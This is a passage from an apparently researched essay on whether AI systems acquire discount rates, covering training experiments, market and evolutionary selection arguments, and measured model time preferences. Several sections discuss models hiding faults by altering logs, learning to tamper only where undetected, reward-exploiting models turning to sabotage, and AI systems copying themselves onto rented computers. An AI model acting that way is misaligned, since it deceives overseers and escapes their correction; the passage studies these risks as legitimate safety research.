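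Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text before developers start to reward it, is a more plausible source of a definite rate. Human text often weighs the present against the future, as in discussions of mortgages and pensions. If a model absorbed a time preference from this text, later reward training in hour-long episodes would do little to change it. But people differ widely in their patience, and a model can imitate any of them. Language models also don't seem to end up with one shared preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had 30 of them choose between short-term and long-term rewards without giving a time horizon, most models picked the long-term reward either almost every time or almost never, and changing the size of that reward made little difference.

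Developers could also include choices with long delays in training, such as asking a model whether it would prefer £100 now or £120 in a year. The later payment is worth about £119 today at a discount rate of 1 percent and about £73 at 50 percent, so the answer to one question can distinguish two rates that a million hour-long episodes could not. The developers can reward the answer they want without waiting a year. This is the best reply to the one-hour example, because it shows that the length of an episode doesn't limit the delays that training can cover. But a model could learn to give the rewarded answer without acting on it elsewhere.

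The same difficulty affects more realistic tasks. Suppose a company wants a model that maximizes its profit over the next year. Year-long episodes would take too long, so the company could instead reward the model each week for actions that seem likely to increase profit over the year. These weekly rewards resemble the overseer's approval in MONA. Carlsmith thinks they could produce a model that pursues the yearly profit, but the model might instead learn to impress whoever assesses its work. The assessor may also be able to tell that a strategy will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. Several long-term goals would then earn the same rewards, so the model could learn the intended horizon but the wrong goal.

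Carlsmith also suspects that long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks will be used to thinking about distant consequences and will be better at predicting them. He calls part of this intuition "very hazy" and points out that even a month is far short of the trillions of years some people worry about.

### Learners with a discount factor of zero

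An older experiment shows that behaviour can depart from the training discount factor even in an agent too simple to have goals. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, wanted to know when learning programs would change their own future circumstances to get better scores. They designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on both moves:

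| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses one point at the next step, so cooperation is worthwhile for any discount factor above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so they expected the agent to defect. The agent consisted of a single number that determined its probability of defecting.

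With an ordinary training method, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune the settings of a training run. Many agents learned at the same time. After a fixed number of steps, the software ranked the agents only by their reward at the last step, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth, then slightly changed the settings of all of them. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and the software made replacements often, the agents frequently learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0 and the rewards had not changed.

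The outer loop favoured cooperation partly because it covered a longer period than the agents' own learning. An agent that has been cooperating gets 0 at the last step if it cooperates again, while one that has been defecting gets −1/2 if it defects again, so the software copies the cooperator. But a longer period can't explain why cooperation also appeared when the software replaced agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also responding to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is benefiting from it.

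They found the same correlation in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 and no outer loop learned to cooperate most of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of defecting came straight after it had defected, when rewards were low. This made defecting look worse than it was. To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent an invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect.

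The Q-learning result came up again in the comments on *non myopia stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought that short-sightedness was the default, partly because nobody had shown otherwise without an outer loop, and another mentioned the Q-learning agent as an example. It is a real counterexample, but too contrived to be much evidence of what usually happens.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They ran several copies of the game and moved each agent to a different copy after every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating.

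Context swapping did not work in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site that learned to predict which articles its users would click on. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the site's predictions improved faster, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. Swapping made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers think this is because the copies of the site became different from one another, so the best predictions for one were no longer the best for another.

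The experiment is good evidence that γ alone doesn't determine how far-sighted an agent's behaviour is. It is weaker evidence about time preference, since an agent that consists of one number has no preferences. It also partly supports the view that designers can set the rate, because the ordinary training method produced the behaviour its discount factor implied. In his 2023 report, Carlsmith took this result as a sign that some common methods confine their incentives to one episode, though he was unsure of the details and warned that developers should check this for each method rather than assume it.

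Carlsmith observes that researchers who try many training methods and keep the best are running an outer loop. He expects this loop to influence models much less than training itself does, which is probably right for a single round of choices. But if developers repeatedly keep the models that do best on long projects, they are selecting for far-sighted behaviour, whatever γ was used in training. This applies even to a method like MONA, which gives no credit for later rewards, if developers choose between the finished models by their long-term results.

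## The case that usefulness, competition and survival decide the rate

Some people expect pressure from customers and competitors to settle an advanced system's discount rate, whatever rate its designers chose. Developers who keep the models that do best on long projects are responding to customers who face competition themselves. A system that abandoned slow projects would lose business to one that finished them, and an agent that spent its resources immediately would soon have fewer than one that saved. But usefulness limits the rate only loosely, while competition for wealth would, under certain conditions, favour the most patient agent.

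### How long a task AI systems can finish

On METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks. The length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

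Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work does not. OpenAI's figures for its own research are lower. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models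 to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice, and that the gap is widening.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

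Even the most generous of these figures requires very little patience. An agent with a discount rate of 50 percent a year would take less than 0.1 percent off the value of a result 16 hours away. An agent with a half-life of three years could still be motivated to finish a year-long project while giving almost no weight to anything thirty years away. Customers who want year-long projects would accept a wide range of discount rates. They would reject a half-life of a few days only if the agent worked solely for the final result.

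An AI system might not need to care about the distant future to do useful long-term work. A builder who gets paid at each stage can finish a house without looking beyond the next payment, and in MONA, an overseer's approval of each step plays a similar role to those payments. An architect may also design a building to last a century because the client asked for that, without caring who lives there in ninety years.

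### Short-sighted systems under human direction

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if it leads to something people can judge on its merits, such as a program or the design of a bridge. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over the next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for doing so until someone has carried it out.

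Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a successful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would have a large advantage over people who use short-term AI. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, competing with a firm made up entirely of AI. The second firm would win easily only if greater intelligence kept improving long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns, as in weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple rules over days and weeks but lose their advantage further ahead.

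They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Executives who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence because, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in an online reply to the essay, executives also depend on experience and on abilities that such tests measure poorly, and companies don't always pick the best candidate. Edelman agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point.

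Training is another obstacle to long-term AI. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 percent of attempts at a 100-step task will earn the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task will. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives.

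The essay's description of reinforcement learning is out of date. It says the method has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. As Newsroom America notes, the method is still hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. Barak and Edelman expected people to keep their advantage in roughly these areas.

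Christiano agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could postpone the danger for some time. But he objected that people would come to depend on these systems, including for protection against other AI. He compared them to people who know nothing about software or logistics but have to supervise the senior engineers building Amazon, who care only about looking good that day. The engineers could criticise each other's proposals and suggest tests, but a layperson would struggle to tell who was right.

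Some dependence is already visible. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. This shows how much they value the agents, but not that they can no longer check the agents' work.

Christiano also described how competition could lengthen a system's horizon without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a company trains a model to write code. It could have people judge the code on paper, or run the code for an hour and reward good results. Running the code becomes the better method as the code gets harder for people to assess, so a company that refused to do it might fall behind. But this method also rewards code that hides its own faults, for example by altering the logs. When the company discovers this weeks later, it penalises the model. The model may learn to leave the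 logs alone, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later, which means it has started to plan for what happens weeks after the job is done.

Ordinary selection could have the same effect. If 95 percent of models had short-term goals and tampered whenever doing so helped them within the hour, a company that discarded the tamperers would be left mostly with the 5 percent that had longer-term goals. Christiano gave a 40 percent chance, which he called a wild guess, that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of 2022.

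Edelman replied that companies would suffer much of the harm from tampering themselves, as they do when an employee falsifies the accounts, and so would have good reason to deal with the cause. Christiano thought that companies would be strongly tempted to train away whatever they noticed, because this is quick and removes the immediate problem. Barak expected companies to give each system a separate, measurable aim, such as making a website load faster, so no system would need to be trained on the company's success a decade later.

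Barak's answer shows that long projects don't require long-sighted systems. It doesn't fully answer Christiano, because his mechanism needs only a delay between the fault and the penalty. But that mechanism gives a model reason to look ahead only as far as someone might still catch and penalise it, which could be months or even years. To care about the next century, the model would also need one of the beyond-episode goals described in the previous section.

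### Markets that favour the patient

Competition for wealth could favour patience much more strongly. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this in 2006, in work on which traders survive in a market over the long run. In a simple version of their model, two agents start with equal wealth, hold the same beliefs and buy the same investments. Each gets the same benefit from any given percentage increase in its spending. Under these assumptions, an agent with a discount factor of β spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth in each period and saves the rest. Both earn the same return on their savings, so after t periods the ratio of their wealth is

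(β₁/β₂)^t.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 saves 99 percent of its wealth in each period, while one with a factor of 0.95 saves 95 percent. After 100 periods, solely because it spends less, the first is about 62 times as rich as the second and owns more than 98 percent of their combined wealth.

Accurate beliefs matter as well as patience. Suppose the agents can also bet on a fair coin in each period, and the patient agent believes the coin lands heads 64 percent of the time. If each agent bets according to its beliefs, the patient agent's losses almost exactly cancel its advantage from saving. A less patient agent with better judgement could therefore end up richer.

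Selection of this kind may help explain why people's discount rates are much higher in experiments than in economists' models. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' discount rates averaged about 33 percent a year, while economists who model whole economies usually use about 5 percent. If patient people own most of the capital, interest rates will mostly reflect their preferences. But the experimental estimates vary greatly with context, so the gap may also come from how researchers measure impatience.

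In the model, agents own their wealth, decide how much to save, and keep the same preferences indefinitely. None of this is true of an AI system that manages a pension fund. The fund's trustees decide how much to pay out and the members receive the money, so the system has no wealth of its own for any time preference to affect. A company that reinvests its profits may outgrow one that pays them out, and its owners may choose an AI adviser that recommends reinvestment. But the market is then selecting between the companies' policies, and an adviser can recommend reinvestment without being patient itself.

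Selection may also be too slow. If each period is a year, the agent with a factor of 0.99 is only about 9 percent richer than the other after two years, and by then a developer may have replaced both. The argument would apply much better to AI systems that could hold property and carry their preferences from one version to the next.

### What evolution suggests

Biologists and economists have used a similar argument to explain why people discount at all. In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers considered a parent who can use a resource now or pass the benefit to a child a generation later. A child carries half of the parent's genes, so a benefit to the child counts half as much in natural selection. If a generation is 30 years, this halving corresponds to a discount rate of (ln 2)/30, or about 2.3 percent a year. Rogers estimated about 2 percent.

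In 2009 the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson derived the discount rate that selection favours when each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's. It equals the death rate plus the rate of population growth. If both rates are 1 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. Growth counts because a child born later makes up a smaller share of a larger population.

The rate is higher when bad years affect everybody at once. Suppose an individual's chance of surviving the year is 90 percent in good conditions and 50 percent in bad ones. If half the population faces good conditions and half faces bad ones every year, 70 percent survive each year, and 49 percent survive two years. If the whole population has a good year and then a bad one, only 45 percent survive both, although the average chance of survival is the same. Robson and Samuelson showed that shared risks like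 this push the evolved discount rate above the sum of the death rate and population growth.

These results don't transfer directly to AI. Developers can copy a model exactly, so the halving in Rogers's argument doesn't apply. Evolution also needed many generations in which patience affected how many descendants people had. Nobody has shown that a model's patience similarly affects how many copies developers make of it.

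### Expecting to be replaced

Survival can also favour impatience. An agent that expects to be gone soon has little reason to wait for anything it must be present to receive, and AI models have short service lives. METR added four successive OpenAI models to its measurements between November 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4. A new release doesn't always end the use of the old one, but suppose a model faces a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, and so stays in service for one year on average. It has a 37 percent chance of lasting a year and a 5 percent chance of lasting three. It would discount rewards it must be present to receive more than four times as fast as an agent with a half-life of three years, even if neither had any pure time preference.

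Retraining creates a similar hazard. A model that expects its developers to change its goals next month can't rely on its later self to carry out its present plans.

How much the risk of retirement matters to a model's discount rate depends on the model's goal. If the goal is to watch a forest grow, the chance of being retired first is a reason to discount. But if the goal is for the forest to exist, the model can plant trees that will keep growing after it is retired. The risk of retirement then reduces the model's ability to look after the forest, but not the value it places on the forest.

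Growiec and Prettner make a related distinction about people. They assume each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a constant yearly chance M of extinction, and they leave out every other reason to discount. A purely selfish person discounts at a rate of about m + M and doesn't care which of the two risks comes true. A person who cares equally about all their descendants discounts at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate, so their rate is about M if births replace deaths.

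Suppose that m is 1 percent and M rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1 to 2 percent, while the rate for a family of constant size rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The family's rate equals M because births offset individual deaths but can't offset extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

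That conclusion depends on the danger being permanent. With a 10 percent risk every year, humanity can expect only about ten more years, so removing a single year's risk gains little. If the risk were 10 percent this year and 0.1 percent in every later year, preventing extinction this year would save an expected future of about a thousand years. In that case, a greater danger now would be a stronger reason to act.

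For AI systems, the closest parallel is the distinction between ending one copy of a model and retiring the whole model. Developers may run thousands of copies at once, and each may stop when its conversation ends. A model that cared about what all its copies achieved would have little reason to discount the future because one copy might end. The hazard that would matter is the rate at which developers retire whole models, since retirement would end all the copies together.

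### Who chooses what gets copied

The main reply to the argument from selection is that AI systems don't breed or reinvest unless people let them. Developers decide which models to copy, adjust and sell, so they can favour either far-sighted or short-sighted ones. Keeping the models that do best on long projects favours far-sighted ones, but developers who judge models by users' ratings at the end of each conversation will tend to keep those that please people quickly. Developers could also deliberately choose short-sighted models because these are easier to supervise.

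Deliberate choices could easily outweigh the advantage that markets give patient agents. In Blume and Easley's model, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gains only about 4 percent on the other each period. A tax that took slightly more than 4 percent of that agent's wealth each period, and nothing from its rival, would reverse the result.

Developers have competitors too, which limits their freedom to choose a model's discount rate. But short-sightedness loses customers only if it makes the model less useful, and the tasks that models can reliably finish today take hours or days. A developer could probably select for a half-life of a few months without losing much business. The developer would lose more business if customers began to hand over projects lasting years and refused to have people check the work at each stage.

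The reply also assumes that developers control the copying. Anyone can already copy and modify models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public, though people still choose which versions spread. If AI systems could earn money and rent computers to run copies of themselves, the variants that kept more resources could spread without anyone choosing them, and Blume and Easley's assumptions would be much closer to the truth.

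## What the discount factor does when language models are trained

Developers can train a language model with any discount factor, but nearly all choose 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found this setting in almost every training framework and few attempts to use another value. Those attempts could help show whether training passes its discount factor on to the model. If it does, a model trained with a lower factor should behave less patiently than one trained with a factor of 1.

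### Why the usual factor is 1

A language model's episode always ends, at a length limit if not before, so its rewards add up to a finite sum without any discount. Often there is only one reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, every token of a correct answer gets a credit of 1, however long the answer is.

A lower factor is also awkward for long answers. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, note that an episode often runs to thousands of tokens, and that successful token-level training has tended to use a factor of 1. With γ = 0.99 per token, the first token of a 2,000-token answer would get about two billionths of the reward. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a lower factor and gradually raising it to 1, but rejects this as impractical because the reward usually comes at the end, where the discount is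 heaviest, and its effective size would keep changing with the factor.

### How a discount taxes length

Suppose an attempt takes T turns and earns a single reward R at the end. At turn t the reward is still T − t turns away, so training credits that turn with

γ^(T−t) R.

With γ = 0.95, the first turn gets a reward of 0.95⁹R, or 0.63R, in a successful 10-turn episode and 0.95¹⁹R, or 0.38R, in a successful 20-turn episode. With γ = 1, it gets the full R in both.

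In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a "length tax". They prove that adding one turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by a fraction 1 − γ (5 percent at γ = 0.95) of the discounted reward still to come. The reduction is the same whether the agent spends a turn checking its work or wastes it.

Steep enough discounting can make it worth risking failure to finish sooner. Judged from its first turn, a 10-turn method that works 60 percent of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.63R, or 0.38R, as much as a 20-turn method that always works.

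With a factor very close to 1, success comes first. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the only reward is 1 for success, a policy's discounted score is approximately

p[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

where p is its chance of success and L is the average length of its successful attempts. At γ = 0.9999 per token, 100 extra tokens cost about 1 percent of the score, so a shorter method wins only if it succeeds almost as often. For any finite set of policies, there is a factor close enough to 1 that the best policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies that tie on success, the shortest successful attempts. How close it has to be depends on the task and on the policies available.

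When R is a penalty, discounting instead gives an agent that expects to fail a reason to take longer, because a penalty 20 turns away weighs less on the first turn than one 10 turns away.

### Shorter answers at about the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested their theory on maths problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning.

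On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the discount shortened the average answer from the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 218 tokens to 170 and left its accuracy at 91.1 percent. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 125 tokens to 109, and its accuracy stayed at about 81 percent. On the harder MATH problems, both models' answers were about 22 percent shorter, and their accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. On a set of olympiad problems, answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell by about one point. Its accuracy rose by ten points on a set of contest problems from 2023, but the set is small, so some of that gain may be luck.

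The discounted models matched the undiscounted ones in accuracy partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor. They tried several factors for each model, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one that gave the shortest answers. The experiment therefore shows that each model had some factor that shortened its answers with little or no loss of accuracy. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, lower factors kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

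The training also needed safeguards. Ayoub and colleagues penalised rapid changes to the model, because a discounted model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They also discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percent, partly because the model sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

### Guessing a number

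Liu and colleagues used a game in which the model finds a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with every guess and never needs more than six guesses. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on this game with different per-turn discount factors. Lower factors led to fewer turns and pushed the model towards binary search.

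This is a good result for discounting, and it also shows that a low discount factor in training need not make a model short-sighted. Every first guess has the same 1 in 50 chance of being right, so guessing 25 is better than guessing 1 only because of what the model will know on its next turn. A model that cared only about the present turn would have no reason to prefer 25. The discount rewarded planning ahead because that was the quickest way to finish.

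### Tasks that need the extra turns

The experiment by Ma and colleagues went the other way. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. Software checks whether the alarms end up as the user asked. Ma and colleagues ran these checks after every turn, rewarded each turn for the progress it made, and added the usual reward for finishing the task. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, three times for each setting, and tested them on 168 others.

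| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% (± 2.5) | 71.5% (± 0.5) |
| 9 billion | 68.2% (± 5.7) | 78.2% (± 2.6) |
| 35 billion | 65.1% (± 7.4) | 78.7% (± 0.9) |

Removing the discount raised the completion rate by about 3 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the three runs. They are large at γ = 0.95, and the smallest model's improvement is barely larger than its standard deviation, so most of the evidence comes from the two larger models. A trend across three sizes is also weak evidence that discounting would hurt a frontier model even more.

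The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models trained with a discount took 9 and 20 percent fewer turns, respectively, than those trained with ordinary GRPO. With the discount, the 9-billion model used 24 turns instead of 31 on hard tasks and 18 instead of 21.5 on medium tasks. Its success rate was also lower, at 10 percent instead of 19 on hard tasks, 65 instead of 79 on medium tasks, and 89 instead of 95 on easy tasks.

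Ma and colleagues also examined groups in which every attempt had succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 percent of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this fell to between 5 and 16 percent. Applying the discount only to such groups lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's performance about half as much as applying it everywhere.

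Ma and colleagues discounted only part of the credit. Another part came from comparing whole attempts without any discount, so at γ = 0.95 the model was trained on two slightly different objectives. That conflict may have caused some of the damage.

The maths results and the AppWorld results are compatible. The maths models were using more words than they needed, and Ayoub and colleagues deliberately chose a mild discount factor. In AppWorld, an agent that has to change settings in several apps can't skip many steps and still finish, and a factor of 0.95 per turn is severe over 30 turns.

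Other experiments with agents suggest that the best discount factor depends on the task. *Back to the Definition* (2026) reports that raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.99 improved scores from 95.6 to 96.9 on simulated household tasks and from 76.3 to 81.0 on simulated shopping, because more of the final reward reached the early steps. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents trained with a method that rewards exploration took more steps as the factor rose from 0.5 to 1. Near 1, they gathered redundant information that interfered with their decisions.

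### Giving up on a line of reasoning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to impatience in this research in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They took a Llama model that had learned to imitate long worked solutions and trained it further with rewards for correct answers, applying a discount factor of 1, 0.999 or 0.99 per token to those rewards.

On 500 problems from MATH, the three models scored 57.8, 55.2 and 47.9 percent (each with the same discount on a separate penalty for repetition). The starting model had scored 50.4 percent, so training with a factor of 0.99 made it worse. Yeo and colleagues also found that the model switched approaches more often at lower factors, using the frequency of the word "alternatively" as a rough measure. In one extract, the model moves within a few lines from the fixed points of a quadratic function to whether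 the function is invertible, and then to the roots of an equation, before writing that finding the roots "seems complicated" and looking for a better way.

Yeo and colleagues hypothesise that this "short-term thinking", which they compare to a failure to delay gratification, arose because only the tokens just before the answer got much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that led there. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since a token 1,000 places before the end gets 37 percent of the reward at a discount factor of 0.999 but only 0.004 percent at 0.99. Their training also penalised wrong answers by up to 10 points, while correct ones earned at most 2. A low factor shrinks distant penalties too, so the model may have been responding to weaker punishment for bad early steps as well as weaker reward for good ones.

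Discounting the repetition penalty had a different effect. With the factor for correct answers held at 1, lowering the factor for repetition from 1 to 0.999 raised the score from 55.7 to 58.0 percent. The penalty then fell mainly on the tokens near the repetition instead of on everything before it, which is not a sign that the model had become more impatient. In both cases, the factor determined which tokens training changed most.

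### The dispute over group-based methods

Researchers disagree about whether a factor below 1 belongs in methods like GRPO. In its simplest form, GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. Liu and colleagues argue that this effectively fixes γ at 1, because the method treats the whole interaction as one action, with no later steps to discount. Giving each turn its own credit by comparing groups would mean restarting the task several times from every turn, which soon requires too much computation. Liu and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method that credits each turn with the discounted reward that follows it. They add that developers who want quick solutions from GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns instead of γ.

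Ma and colleagues attribute the same view to *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), although the guide's formal objective includes a discount factor. By contrast, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a group-based method that discounts rewards turn by turn, and says that choosing the right γ is crucial to the method's success.

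Liu and colleagues are right about the simplest form of GRPO, but a designer can work around the problem. Ayoub and colleagues reduced the reward for the whole attempt according to its length, which doesn't require separate credit for each turn. Ma and colleagues also trained a group-based method with γ = 0.95, and it worked, but less well than with γ = 1. The remaining disagreement is therefore about when discounting helps.

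However, group comparison can greatly amplify the effect of a slight discount. GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 200, and the discount factor is 0.9999. Their rewards are 0.990 and 0.980. After the division, the short answer is reinforced and the long one discouraged as strongly as if the first had been right and the second wrong. With a factor of 1, the rewards would be equal and neither answer would be reinforced or discouraged. A factor of 0.9999 may therefore train the model strongly towards brevity on every problem it has already mastered.

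### Turns and tokens are not days

In all these experiments, the discount factor applies to each step of the model's own activity, not to each unit of calendar time. A step can be a whole attempt at a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies a factor across successive attempts at the same task and reports that 0.6 worked best on a box-pushing puzzle and on simulated shopping.

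The difference between turns and time matters most for agents that have to wait. Suppose an agent can order a part from a supplier, which takes 5 turns and a month of waiting, or build the part itself, which takes 10 turns and an afternoon. With γ = 0.95 per turn and the same reward R at the end, the first turn gets 0.81R if the agent orders the part and 0.63R if it builds it. Training would therefore favour ordering, even though it takes a month. A low discount factor can teach an agent to accept long delays, as long as it takes few turns in the meantime.

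These results give some support to the view that designers can set the rate, since changing one number in training reliably changed how the models behaved. But the visible change was that the models used fewer reasoning tokens and fewer turns, and sometimes did worse on the task as a result. The early switching that Yeo and colleagues found looks more like impatience, but it happened within single answers to maths problems, where no later outcome was at stake. None of the experiments shows that training a model with a lower γ makes it value next year's outcomes less.

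### An experiment that seems to be missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models trained with different discount factors later make different choices about delayed outcomes, although one could easily be in the appendix of a paper about something else. The experiment would be fairly inexpensive to run.

Researchers could train copies of one model on tasks like AppWorld's, with discount factors (γ) of 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.8 per turn. The tasks should contain no choices between earlier and later rewards. Each factor would need perhaps ten runs, because Ma and colleagues' results at 0.95 varied so much between runs. Researchers should also train another set of copies with γ = 1 and an explicit length penalty, adjusted until their attempts are as short as those of the 0.95 copies. This comparison is needed to distinguish the effects of discounting from the effects of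 learning to be brief.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) already provides a suitable set of 768 questions. Each asks a model to advise a user who can have one sum now or another after a delay. The questions combine 8 ratios between the sums, 12 delays and 8 scales of payment. The model must answer in a few words, so a habit of brevity would have little effect on the result.

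Testing the copies only on advice about money would not be enough, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a model's time preference shifts with the context. The copies should also face tasks like ordering or building the part, in which the plan with fewer turns takes longer in calendar time. If the training factor becomes a time preference, the copies trained at 0.95 should recommend taking the money now more often than the copies trained at 1, and should lean towards building the part that afternoon. If the copies learn only brevity from the factor, their advice about money should stay the same and they should order the part. If the copies with the length penalty also start to recommend taking the money now, learning to be brief would be enough to explain the change.

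Such training seems more likely to teach a model only to be brief, since it would never present a choice that separates one annual discount rate from another. But narrow training sometimes has broad effects. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit their rewards could go on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage. A model that learns to hurry through its tasks might also give hurried advice about a pension.

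## Time preferences measured in current models, and attempts to change them

Some people doubt that a language model has a single discount rate that can be set. On this view, it has many response patterns, each tied to a certain kind of question. It might recommend waiting when a question looks like a compound interest exercise and acting at once when a question looks like an emergency, without comparing the two on a common scale.

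This view can be tested, because a real discount rate should predict new choices. A rate that fits a model's choices about next month should also fit its choices about five years from now. It should hold when the wording changes slightly, and it should apply to more than money. Researchers have tested models across delays and wordings, but have done much less to compare money with anything else.

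### A hundred dollars now or more later

The most careful measurements come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could have $100 now or a larger sum in 1 month, 6 months, 1 year or 5 years, and asked it to explain its choice. They tried 240 combinations of delay and sum, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. The 16 models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, so they don't include the leading models of late 2026.

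Fish and colleagues then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A model with a rate of 5 percent should take the $100 if next year's sum is below about $105 and wait if it is above. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between the choices that rate implies and the model's actual choices. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, and a perfectly consistent one 1.

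Fourteen of the 16 models had discount rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent a year. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.4 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3 percent. All 16 rates were far below the average of about 33 percent for adults in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher, with GPT-5 at 0.98.

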